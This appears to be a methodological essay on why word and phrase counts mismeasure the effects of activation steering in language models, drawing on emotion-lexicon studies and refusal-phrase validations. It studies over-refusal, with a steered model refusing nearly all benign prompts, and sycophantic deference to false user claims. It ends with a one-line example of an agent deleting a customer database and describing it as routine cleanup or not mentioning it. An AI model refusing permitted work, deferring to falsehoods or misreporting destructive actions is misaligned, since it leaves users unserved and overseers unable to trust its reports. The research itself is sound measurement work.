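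For example, suppose a researcher asks five colleagues to write lists of cheerful words without consulting each other, and steering changes the hit rates on these lists by +32, +27, +25, +4 and −6 percent. If only the three lists with large increases contain "love*", the researcher should recalculate the results without it. If those increases then shrink to 5 percent or less, the apparent agreement came mostly from counting the same word three times. People's lists are most likely to share the obvious words, which are also the words most likely to appear in the steering prompts, so the researcher should remove the prompt words from every list before comparing the results.

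## Whether word counts detect a change that is known to have occurred

A word count can rank texts correctly and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether an intervention changed them. For example, if steering only makes a model open every reply with "I'm happy to help", the average count of cheerful words rises, although within each condition the replies with more of these words may still be the more cheerful ones. A count may also be too noisy to rank any two texts reliably, while its average over hundreds of texts shows a real shift.

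Medical researchers use the term responsiveness for a measure's ability to detect a change in the thing it is supposed to measure. Steering studies depend on responsiveness because they compare a model with and without an intervention. For the any-hit score, it follows from recall and specificity. If both stay the same under steering, then

change in any-hit score = (recall + specificity − 1) × change in true share

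The cheerfulness lexicon had a recall of 75 percent and a specificity of 87.5 percent, so the any-hit score changes by 0.625 times the change in the true share of cheerful texts. If the true share rises from 20 to 40 percent, the score rises only from 25 to 37.5 percent. With a list whose recall and specificity were both 50 percent, the score would not change.

### Why a large effect does not validate the measure

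Researchers often express a difference between two groups as an effect size. A common one is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Mokkink and colleagues argue that comparing the effect sizes of different measures can be informative about their responsiveness, but only if researchers have an expectation about the size of the true effect. Their argument appears in a reply published with Angst (2011), *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, which defends treating the health questionnaire with the largest effect size as the most responsive. Angst reasons that if two questionnaires go to the same patients at the same times, the treatment is the same for both, so any difference in effect size must come from the questionnaires. Mokkink and colleagues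 imagine a treatment with a moderate effect and three questionnaires that give effect sizes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. The one with 0.4 is probably the best, and the one with 0.8 may be registering change in people who did not change.

The reply is more convincing for steering. A list that shares words with the steering vector tends to show a large effect whether or not the target behavior changed, so choosing the list with the largest effect would favor circular measures. Researchers also can't learn from the steering experiment itself how responsive the measure is. If the count barely changes, either the steering failed or the list didn't capture its effect. To tell which, they have to produce a change in behavior and confirm it by means other than the count.

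### Happy and sad writers

In *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis*, Kleinberg (2020) randomly assigned 517 online participants to watch one of three two-minute videos. The happy group watched the song "Hakuna Matata" from *The Lion King*, the sad group watched the death of the young lion's father, and the neutral group watched a documentary about magnets. The participants then rated their emotions on a nine-point scale and wrote at least 500 characters about how they felt at that moment. The texts averaged 122 words and differed little in length between groups.

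The ratings confirmed that the videos worked. Average happiness was 6.06 in the happy group, 4.75 in the neutral group and 2.87 in the sad group. Kleinberg scored the texts with six lexicons, including the NRC lexicon that Niranjan and colleagues used for their steered conversations. LIWC Tone is a summary score from 0 to 100 that is higher when positive words outweigh negative ones. The last two columns show how much of the variance in people's ratings each text score explained:

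| Measure | Happy vs. sad (d) | Happy vs. neutral (d) | Neutral vs. sad (d) | Happiness explained | Sadness explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated happiness | 1.60 | 0.65 | 0.96 | – | – |
| LIWC Tone | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 31% | 26% |
| AFINN | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 29% | 24% |
| Jockers | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 29% | 22% |
| Bing | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 27% | 23% |
| SenticNet 4 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 28% | 15% |
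| NRC | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 16% | 11% |

All six lexicons separated the happy group from the sad group, so they can detect a large change in mood. Some were much more sensitive than others, but longer lists were not better: AFINN, with 2,477 terms, did about twice as well as NRC, with 13,891.

The comparison between the happy and neutral groups is closer to a typical steering experiment, which compares steered text with the model's ordinary output. The lexicons did much worse on this comparison. Self-rated happiness differed by a d of 0.65, but the text scores differed by only 0.16 to 0.30. Only LIWC Tone had a 99 percent confidence interval that clearly excluded zero (0.03 to 0.58). A researcher who used the NRC lexicon could easily have concluded that the happy video had no effect.

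### Clear group differences, weak individual scores

Kleinberg stresses that even the best lexicon left 69 percent of the variance in happiness unexplained. Groups of texts could still differ clearly, because averaging removes much of the variation between individual texts.

LIWC Tone averaged 51.8 in the happy group and 18.6 in the sad group, but the scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 38.9 and 27.5. With 175 happy and 169 sad writers, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

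√(38.9²/175 + 27.5²/169) ≈ 3.6

The 33-point difference is about nine times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet a randomly chosen happy text scored higher than a randomly chosen sad one only about 74 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For the NRC lexicon the figure was 60 percent, even though the difference between the groups was still 3.6 standard errors.

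The 31 percent figure also overstates how well LIWC Tone measures individuals, because the videos themselves increased the spread in happiness. The published averages, standard deviations and correlation imply that LIWC Tone explained only about 21 percent of the variance among people who had seen the same video. However, some of the unexplained variance may be due to errors in the self-ratings, which no word list could explain.

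This much noise is acceptable if a steering study reports only the averages of two conditions, but not if it uses the count to identify which completions were successfully steered or correlates the count with another property of each completion.

The experiment favored word lists. Participants knew the study was about their feelings, had just rated eight emotions, and were told to write about how they felt. Some may also have described the video, and a sentence about a lion cub finding its dead father would add negative words regardless of how the writer felt. A steering vector can similarly add the vocabulary of its example texts to a model's output.

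Three types of sentiment classifier trained on film reviews did no better than the lexicons on the same texts. Their accuracy at telling happy from sad texts was not significantly above chance, so replacing a word list with a trained model does not guarantee a more responsive measure.

*Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (Kahn, Tobin and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which LIWC's emotion counts differed as expected between sad and amusing memories and between reactions to sad and amusing film clips. But the counts were only weakly related to differences in personality and in how emotionally people tend to react.

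### The Facebook contagion experiment

One of the largest experiments to use emotion words as its outcome took place on Facebook in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, changed the News Feeds of 689,003 users for a week. For some users, Facebook hid some of their friends' posts that contained at least one positive word from LIWC's 2007 dictionary. For others, it hid some posts with at least one negative word. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden on a given viewing. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

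The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in the users' own posts, again measured with LIWC. The researchers used percentages instead of raw counts because users wrote less when their feeds contained fewer emotional posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3 percent fewer words, which would have lowered a raw count of any kind of word.

| Posts hidden | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
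|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 percentage points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 percentage points (d = 0.02) |

These effects are tiny. A drop of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word per 1,000 words. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.02 means a random control user would score higher than a random experimental user about 50.6 percent of the time. Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, where they would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

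Two of the published figures seem to be misprints. The paper gives a d of 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but the reported t-value of 2.71 implies a d of about 0.01. It gives a p-value below 0.003 for the rise in positive words, but the t-value of 2.19 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

Because Kramer and colleagues assigned users at random, their experiment is good evidence that the filter changed the users' words. They also concluded that emotions had spread from one user to another, but they had no reports of how users felt. Users may have copied their friends' language or adapted to the prevailing tone. The researchers also used the same dictionary to choose which posts to hide and to score the result. If seeing fewer posts with "happy" makes people write "happy" less often, the score falls even if their mood stays the same.

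Kramer and colleagues considered this objection and argued that mimicry alone cannot explain why users who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, replies that hiding posts of one kind also changes the share of the other. According to Kramer and colleagues, 46.8 percent of posts contained a positive word and 22.4 percent a negative one. If no post contained both, hiding half of the positive posts would raise the share of negative posts from 22.4 to 29.2 percent (22.4/76.6). Users might then have copied the more prominent negative language.

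This reply depends on how many posts contained both positive and negative words, as Panger acknowledges in an earlier article. Hiding positive posts raises the share of negative ones only if fewer than 46.8 percent of the negative posts also contain a positive word. If the two kinds of words occur independently, the share stays the same. Kramer told Panger that he did not know how many posts contained both, so neither side's explanation of the cross-effect is secure. The cross-effect is also the weakest part of the statistical evidence.

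Panger also points out that users may hide what they feel. Somebody who envies a friend's holiday photos is unlikely to say so to their friends, so counting words in posts could miss the reaction that worried Facebook's critics. One of the studies that Kramer and colleagues cited in support of LIWC had also found that the tool could not distinguish groups expressing negative emotion from groups expressing neutral emotion.

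Most of the public controversy was about ethics. Verma wrote on behalf of the journal, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent. The more important omission for measurement is that nobody asked even a small sample of the users about their mood.

### Changes in everyday emotion

In one later study, Panger had 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users report their emotions for a week and rate the emotional content of their own recent posts. LIWC's score, positive minus negative words, correlated at about 0.2 with the writers' ratings of individual posts, and at 0.27 when Panger pooled each person's posts. Its correlation with the emotions people reported in daily life was only 0.09 on Facebook and 0.06 on Twitter, and neither was statistically significant. The median Facebook post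 had just eight words, which leaves few for a word list to match.

These comparisons are between people. Testing whether the count changes when the same person's emotions change is a closer parallel to steering. In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded snippets of everyday conversation from 185 students, who also reported their emotions several times a day. Across 1,579 matched observations, LIWC's emotion scores did not significantly track changes in the reported emotions. People who listened to the recordings did better, with standardized associations of 0.37 for positive and 0.16 for negative emotion. But they could also hear tone of voice, so their advantage does not show that LIWC missed information in the words.

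Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…*, made a fairer comparison using Facebook posts. In four studies, people's use of emotion words and how they felt did not predict each other, but human judges' ratings of the same posts did predict how people felt. When the researchers simulated much larger samples, the relation between emotion words and feelings became statistically significant, but in three of six models it was in the wrong direction.

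The contrast with Kleinberg's results probably arises mainly because the videos produced large differences in mood and the participants wrote about that mood. In ordinary conversation, people's feelings change less sharply and they mostly talk about other things. A lexicon that works well on a model's answers to "How are you feeling?" may therefore work poorly on the same model's answers to questions about tax or cooking.

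### What averages over large populations can show

Defenders of word-count dictionaries can point out that many studies need only averages, which can respond to real causes. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn et al., 2014) found that rainfall affected the emotional content of posts by millions of Facebook users. Posts do not cause rain, so reverse causation is not a concern.

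Averaging doesn't help if the words are misleading, as "lol", "love" and "good" were when Jaidka and colleagues compared US counties. This affected labMT as well as LIWC, and removing 15 words from labMT changed its correlation with happiness from −0.07 to 0.16. But a shorter list of less ambiguous positive words had the expected correlation without any removals, and so did the lists of negative words.

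The researchers also asked 2,321 individual Facebook users the same survey questions. Among these users, LIWC's positive emotion score correlated weakly and positively with well-being (0.04), whereas the correlation across counties was negative. The county result partly reflects differences in income and education, and most of the associations shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for these.

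A word list that ranks counties wrongly might still detect that one county had become happier if its residents' way of writing stayed the same. Randomized experiments and steering experiments avoid the confounding between counties because both conditions start with the same kind of writer. But steering can change how the writer uses words, which would reintroduce the confounding. If a vector makes a model more informal, the model may write "lol" and "love" more often for the same reason that residents of some counties do.

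This and Kleinberg's experiment suggest that a dictionary can detect a difference between groups of texts if someone has checked its frequent words, the difference is large, the texts concern the property in question, and the groups use the listed words in the same way.

### From human writers to language models

For language models too, a lexicon can miss a moderate change but detect a large one, and its average score can be precise even when it scores individual texts poorly.

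The weak link between people's words and their feelings does not readily apply to steering studies. The studies of human writers compared word counts with private emotions that the writers could conceal. A change toward a cheerful tone is easier to check, because readers can assess the tone from the text. If the claim is instead that the model has an internal emotional state, researchers can't use self-reports as they would with people, because steering may directly change the words the model uses to report on itself.

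A sad film affects a person's vocabulary mainly by changing what they feel and think about, whereas a steering vector could promote sad words without the other changes that usually accompany them in human writing. The finding that sad people use more sad words is therefore only weak evidence that a model using more sad words has changed in any other way.

Effect sizes are also hard to compare between people and models. Kleinberg's texts came from 517 writers with different habits, which increased the standard deviation and lowered d. Completions of one prompt by one model usually vary less. If steering adds two hits per text, d is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 4, but 2 when the standard deviation is 1. A low sampling temperature makes a model's output less varied, so it can raise d even when steering adds the same number of hits.

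Researchers can still adapt Kleinberg's design by asking the unsteered model to answer the experiment's prompts in a cheerful, neutral or gloomy tone, having readers confirm that the tones differ, and then scoring the texts with the planned lexicon. They can also mix neutral and cheerful texts in known proportions to see how small a change the lexicon detects. If replacing 20 percent of the neutral texts with cheerful ones doesn't detectably raise the count, then an unchanged count under steering is poor evidence that steering failed. A lexicon that passes this test can detect cheerfulness produced by instructions, but researchers would still need to read steered completions to find out whether it detects cheerfulness produced by steering equally well.

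## Refusal phrases and errors that change with steering strength

Refusals should be easier to count than moods, because chat models often decline requests in the same few words. Many steering studies therefore measure refusal with a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". Several teams have checked such lists against human labels or a model judge. Their results differ widely, and a list's accuracy can change a lot as steering gets stronger.

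### How a phrase list scores refusals

The refusal rate is usually the share of responses that contain at least one phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list in *SCANS*, by Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), includes "I cannot", "I apologize", "As an AI language model" and "It is illegal". *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), uses similar phrases but counts only responses that start with one. This rule avoids some false hits but misses refusals that come later in a response. One response in the study began by offering to help write a browser extension, then declined because the extension would discriminate by ethnicity.

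Phrase lists miss soft refusals, in which the model declines without a stock phrase. When someone asked a model for an article arguing that 5G causes COVID-19, it called the article false and harmful and provided a fact-check instead. That response contains none of the phrases that Wang, Hu and colleagues listed. People can reliably recognize such refusals. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two researchers independently labeled 100 exchanges and agreed every time on whether the model had complied. They also agreed closely on whether each refusal was explicit or implicit.

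Lists also produce false hits when a model apologizes or adds a warning and then helps anyway. "I'm sorry to hear that your printer has stopped working" could introduce a good repair guide. Other replies are hard even for a person to classify. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It replied, "It is generally not recommended to kill a Python process", and suggested restarting the process or the computer. The SCANS list includes "It is not recommended to", which would match this reply without the word "generally".

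### How errors change the measured effect

Let π be the true refusal rate and q the rate that the phrase list reports. The formula for the any-hit score then becomes

q = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

If recall and specificity are the same with and without steering, the change in q equals the change in π times (recall + specificity − 1), as it did for the cheerfulness lexicon.

With a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.75, so a true increase of 20 percentage points appears as an increase of 15. The measured effect has the right sign as long as the multiplier is positive, which is the case whenever the list flags refusals more often than it flags other responses.

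None of this holds if steering changes the errors. Suppose the true refusal rate rises from 30 to 50 percent, but the steered model declines in more varied language and recall falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The list then reports 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 27.5 percent before steering and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 27.5 percent after it. The effect has vanished from the data. The following table compares this case with some others:

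| True rate | Recall | Specificity | Observed rate | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 50% | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 27.5% → 42.5% | +15 points |
| 30% → 50% | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 27.5% → 27.5% | 0 |
| 30% → 50% | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 27.5% → 22.5% | −5 points |
| 30% → 30% | 0.8 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 27.5% → 32% | +4.5 points |
| 30% → 30% | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.95 → 0.85 | 27.5% → 34.5% | +7 points |

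In the last two rows, the model refuses as often as before. The count of refusal phrases rises in one row because the refusals have become more formulaic, and in the other because the model adds more warnings to answers that are still helpful.

The general formula covers all of these cases. With R for recall, S for specificity, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for unsteered and steered text,

q₁ − q₀ = (R₁ + S₁ − 1)(π₁ − π₀) + (R₁ − R₀)π₀ + (S₀ − S₁)(1 − π₀)

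The first term is the real effect multiplied by the list's accuracy on steered text. The other two are artifacts of the changes in recall and specificity. In the second row of the table, the first term is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 and the second is −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09, so they cancel.

The size of the artifacts depends on how often the unsteered model refuses. If it refuses 95 percent of the prompts, a fall in recall from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the observed refusal rate by 28.5 points, while a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.85 raises it by only 0.5. If it refuses 5 percent, the same changes lower the rate by 1.5 points and raise it by 9.5. Missed refusals are therefore the main concern with harmful prompts, and false hits are the main concern with harmless ones.

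### A phrase list checked at eight steering strengths

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied how strongly they had to steer a model before it refused more often. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many components, each with its own direction. For each feature, they generated responses to 100 safety-related prompts while adding its direction to the activations at several strengths, from 0 to 20. They recorded the lowest strength at which the refusal rate, measured with a phrase list, rose by at least 10 percentage points.

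Features whose directions lie close to those of many other features tended to need less steering. The strongest rank correlation was −0.546, for 73 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. If this holds up, researchers could predict which features are easy to steer before running experiments.

Khan and colleagues checked the phrase list against an independent judge on 160 completions, with ten refusals and ten non-refusals at each of eight steering strengths. The list matched 46 of the 80 refusals and one of the 80 non-refusals, for a recall of 57.5 percent and a specificity of almost 99 percent. It mainly missed soft refusals, such as a reply objecting that the request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype".

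Overall, the list agreed with the judge on 78.1 percent of the completions, but on only 60 percent at a strength of 10 and 50 percent at a strength of 20. In a sample that is half refusals, agreement is the average of recall and specificity, so the multiplier (recall + specificity − 1) is twice the agreement minus 1:

| Steering strength | Completions | Agreement | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 120 | 86% | 0.72 |
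| 10 | 20 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 |

The first row follows from the published totals. Recall was about 73 percent at strengths up to 5. Because the whole sample had only one false hit, recall must have been 20 or 30 percent at a strength of 10, and zero or 10 percent at a strength of 20. The overall figure of 57.5 percent is therefore too low for weak steering and too high for strong steering.

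Suppose a model refused half of all prompts at every strength. With these errors, a researcher using the list would measure a refusal rate of nearly 40 percent under weak steering, about 10 percent at a strength of 10 and close to zero at 20. The measured rate would fall even though only the wording of the refusals had changed.

Twenty completions per strength give only rough estimates. But agreement was 55 percent at the two highest strengths combined and 86 percent at the lower ones, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

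It is less clear that the list gave the wrong result. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to repetitive output that contains no refusal phrases. The list would not count such output as a refusal, so it would disagree with the judge only if the judge labeled the output a refusal. If the output was gibberish, leaving it out of the count was arguably correct.

Model judges sometimes label a response as a refusal even though it contains a substantive answer. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that a detection procedure with a model judge had labeled as refusals, and found substantive answers in 27.2 percent of them.

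In the main experiment, Khan and colleagues also removed very short, repetitive or improbable completions before calculating the refusal rate. About 24 percent of the output at layer 20 failed this filter. The filter probably reduced the problem at high strengths, but the refusal rates cover only the completions that remained coherent.

### Does undercounting make the results conservative?

Khan and colleagues argue that their results are conservative. They reason that because the list misses refusals, each feature seems to need more steering than it does. This should weaken the correlations, so the true relationship is "probably stronger than reported".

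The claim about steering strength is correct if the list's error rates are constant. With the overall multiplier of 0.56, the actual refusal rate has to rise by about 18 points for the measured rate to rise by 10. But if recall rises with steering, features can seem to need less steering than they do. For example, if a model refuses half of the prompts at every steering strength and recall rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the measured rate rises by 10 points, enough to pass the threshold, although the actual refusal rate hasn't changed.

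The claim about correlations is weaker. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the features, and a constant undercount has the same effect as a higher threshold. Khan and colleagues found that the correlations were stable at thresholds from 5 to 20 points. An observed rise of 5 points corresponds to a true rise of about 9, close to the 10 they wanted to measure, so correcting a constant undercount would probably change the correlations little.

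Missed refusals may still weaken the correlations. They make the measured effect of steering smaller relative to the random variation among 100 prompts, so it is harder to rank the features correctly. This would support Khan and colleagues' argument only if the list misses refusals equally often for all features.

That assumption is doubtful, because the direction of steering can affect how a model refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered three models along 11 directions, each derived from a different kind of refusal. Strong steering produced high refusal rates along nearly all of them, but the wording differed. When steered along a direction derived from requests that treat the model as human, the model stressed that it was not human. It briefly expressed confusion when the direction came from incomplete requests. A word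 list with "As an AI" but without "I don't understand" would count many more refusals for the first direction than for the second. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly finds that steering changes both how often models refuse and the reasons they give.

An invented example shows how this could affect a ranking. Steering with feature A or feature B at a strength of 3 raises the true refusal rate from 20 to 40 percent. The list has a recall of 60 percent without steering, 70 percent with A and 50 percent with B, and no false hits:

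| | True rate | Observed rate | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 12% | – |
| Feature A | 40% | 28% | +16 points |
| Feature B | 40% | 20% | +8 points |

Feature A passes the 10-point threshold and feature B does not, so A looks easier to steer even though both have the same effect.

Differences in recall may well be related to the positions of the features, in which case they would do more than add noise. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbors of easily steered features point more toward the average direction of the refusal features they had selected (mean alignment 0.129, against 0.038 for hard-to-steer features). Steering a feature with such neighbors may produce refusals with standard phrases, while steering an isolated feature may produce soft refusals that the list misses. The phrase list would then exaggerate the correlation or even create it.

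There is no direct evidence that this happened, and many of the results rely on steering strengths at which the list worked fairly well. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, 87 of the 88 features that passed the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. But undercounting alone does not make a result conservative. To support the claim that it does here, the researchers would have to check the list separately for features with many neighbors and features with few.

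### Why validation studies disagree

Other researchers have found recall as low as Khan and colleagues did, or lower. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which concerns biosecurity risks, tests a published list of 31 phrases on 200 responses from 32 unsteered models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a study of refusal steering in models that reason before answering, tests a list on responses to 50 harmful instructions.

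Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, found the opposite problem. They studied how unsteered models responded to students defending computer networks in a competition. Their patterns agreed with the majority vote of three annotators on 80 percent of 200 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60. The patterns flagged 50 percent of the responses, while the annotators considered only 35 percent to be refusals. These figures imply 65 correct hits, 35 false hits and 5 missed refusals:

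| Study | Responses | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 160 | 57.5% | 99% |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200 | 56% | 96% |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 50 | 36% | 100% |
| Campbell and colleagues | 200 | 93% | 73% |

One likely reason for the difference is the breadth of the lists. Campbell and colleagues counted warnings such as "could be used for" and "potentially malicious" as signs of refusal. In cybersecurity, an answer that explains how to remove a suspicious file could easily contain either phrase. Their definition of refusal also included generic advice that avoids usable details, which a study with a narrower definition would count as an answer.

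How Campbell and colleagues selected their sample may matter even more. They describe the 200 responses as random, but their patterns flagged only 12.2 percent of all 2,390 responses. A random sample of 200 should contain about 24 flagged responses, and theirs contained 100. Perhaps they drew equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. If so, the patterns' recall in the full data would be about 64 percent and their specificity about 95 percent, much like the lists in the other studies. False hits and missed refusals would nearly cancel out, and the reported rates would not be the "conservative upper bounds" that Campbell and colleagues take them to be.

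False hits could also distort their main comparison. Their patterns flagged 30.5 percent of responses to prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 percent of responses to other prompts. But answers about exploits are more likely to mention that something is potentially malicious, even when the model doesn't refuse. If models truly refused 10 percent of both kinds of prompt and recall was 90 percent, specificities of 76 and 98 percent would produce nearly the same two rates. The models may well have refused the first kind more often, but measuring by how much would require validating the patterns separately on each kind of prompt.

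The most favorable results for string matching come from Cao and colleagues (2024), who steered chat models to stop refusing safe questions that only sound dangerous. They hired three people to judge responses from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, and found that string matching gave refusal rates close to the human ones. They also noted that steered models may use more fixed phrases, which their list of refusal phrases covered well.

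The list and the raters could have produced similar refusal rates while classifying individual responses differently, because false hits can offset missed refusals. The similarity also depends on the models, since a list will do well on models that nearly always open a refusal with the same words. The lists in the 2026 studies missed many refusals because the models declined in less direct language.

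The observation about fixed phrases suggests that steering raised recall, whereas recall fell under strong steering in Khan and colleagues' study. Both can be true, because moderate steering toward refusal may make a model repeat its standard refusal phrases, while excessive steering makes the text incoherent. Cao and colleagues recommend strengths between 2 and 4 because larger values sometimes produced nonsense. Their strengths are not directly comparable with Khan and colleagues' because the two teams used different kinds of vectors in different models. Incoherent text can still contain refusal phrases. One response that Cao and colleagues generated at a strength of 10 begins "I cannot fulfill your", so their phrase list would count it as a refusal regardless of what followed.

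Cao and colleagues' two main claims are that their steering reduced needless refusals and that it largely avoided a decline in refusals of harmful requests. Higher recall after steering would make the measured reduction smaller than the real one, so the first claim would be conservative. But it could also hide a decline in refusals of harmful requests.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also compared string matching with human labels in 2024. They report that it caught most refusals of safe prompts that sound harmful, but that it had a "minor gap" on harmful prompts, which they do not quantify. Harmful prompts may draw more responses that fall between refusal and compliance, like the fact-check about 5G. They used a trained classifier called WildGuard for their main safety results and kept string matching for following general trends, where it had given similar results in preliminary tests. String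 matching can still get a trend wrong if its recall changes over the course of that trend.

Researchers sometimes rely on a validation of string matching that was done on older models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites the human evaluation in SCANS to justify string matching on the same set of prompts, but applies it to Gemma models trained in different ways. It also warns that string matching depends on consistent refusal phrasing, which base models do not reliably produce. The accuracy of a phrase list therefore depends on the model and its training as well as on the prompts. Steering in effect creates another model, so the list needs to be checked on the steered model too.

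### Why a refusal rate does not measure harm

Even a perfect refusal count would not measure how harmful a model's responses are. A model can comply with a harmful request without producing anything harmful. When Wang, Hu and colleagues asked for an article claiming that 5G causes COVID-19, one version of a model wrote an article but called the idea a "scientific delusion" and argued against it. It would be correct to count this response as a non-refusal, but wrong to assume that it was therefore harmful. A model can also apologize, say that it cannot help and then provide dangerous information. A phrase list would count that response as a refusal.

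Refusal can also rise without making a model safer in any useful sense. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B along a direction derived from refusals of unsafe requests, and used WildGuard to measure how often it refused:

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |

With stronger steering, the model refused almost everything, including the benign prompts, which it no longer distinguished from the harmful ones. On the harmful prompts alone, this looks like a small improvement.

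Some studies measure refusal and harm separately. Si and colleagues used string matching and human evaluation to find refusals of safe prompts, and the Llama Guard classifier to decide whether responses to harmful prompts were harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* makes the same division and describes refusal and harm as different constructs that need different instruments.

A harm classifier can substitute for a refusal detector when prompts are harmful, but not when they are harmless. *Beyond a Single Direction* used a version of Llama Guard to detect refusals of harmful instructions, and it correctly identified 84 percent of the refusals and 88 percent of the other responses. This is plausible because a safe response to a harmful instruction is usually a refusal. But a harm classifier should label both a fish soup recipe and a refusal to provide one as safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared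 Llama Guard with string matching on safe prompts, and Llama Guard usually detected fewer refusals in models with further training.

A low harm score is also ambiguous, because a model can get one either by refusing harmful requests or by producing gibberish. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) therefore scores coherence and refusal as well as harm. In one test, an unsteered Qwen model refused all 313 harmful requests and had an average coherence score of 95, which indicates that it understood the requests and declined them.

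## Changed words without changed behavior, and the reverse

Steering can make a model praise its users more without making it defer to them more, or the reverse. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) produced both results in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions in which the user also proposes an answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In the main experiments they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so agreement with a false claim was a sign of deference rather than ignorance. They then built separate steering vectors for agreeing with false claims and for praising the user.

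In Qwen3-30B, the praise vector changed the share of responses with praise by 9.34 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other behaviors by at most 0.42 points. The agreement vector changed deference to false claims by 16.63 points and the other behaviors by at most 1.02.

A researcher who measured deference by counting words such as "brilliant" and "insightful" would probably misread both experiments, concluding that the praise vector changed deference and the agreement vector did not. This is an extrapolation, because Vennemeyer and colleagues detected praise with a trained classifier instead of a word list. The praise vector was also less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where it changed praise by 38.75 points and another behavior by 7.89.

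With two results from other studies, these experiments illustrate all four combinations:

| | Target behavior changed | Target behavior hardly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | Steering toward weddings produced wedding words and texts about weddings | Steering toward praise produced praise but little extra deference |
| Words hardly changed | Steering toward agreement produced deference but little extra praise | Steering toward sycophancy left a model's preference for true statements almost unchanged |

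The wedding result comes from Turner and colleagues, and the example in which neither changed comes from *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024). Pres, Ruis and colleagues tested whether a sycophancy vector made Llama 2 less truthful by measuring the likelihood the model assigned to prepared true and false answers. The vector changed the answers' log-likelihood scores by 0.01 or less, while a method designed to increase truthfulness changed them by up to 0.08. The researchers did not count words, but a vector that barely changed the likelihood of whole answers would probably not change a word count much either.

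### When the words are part of the behavior

When steering targets a topic or a style, the words are part of the behavior. A model can hardly write at length about weddings without using wedding vocabulary, and a formal style consists largely of formal words and constructions. A word list may miss some of them, but a longer list would help. Pres and colleagues consider the wedding list effective for a topic but less suitable for abstract behaviors that have no clear vocabulary.

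One way to judge a target is to imagine rewriting the text without the listed words. A wedding speech would no longer be recognizable as one if it had no wedding words. But a refusal is still a refusal without its apologies, as soft refusals show, and the same is true of a lie without "honestly" and "to be frank."

A model's words are at most a sign of honesty, deference or risky action. Whether "The warranty covers water damage" is honest or a lie depends on what the model has read in the contract. The answer "18 − 12 is 5" can be deference to a user who gave that answer, even though it contains no flattering words. An agent that deletes a customer database might describe the step as routine cleanup or not mention it.

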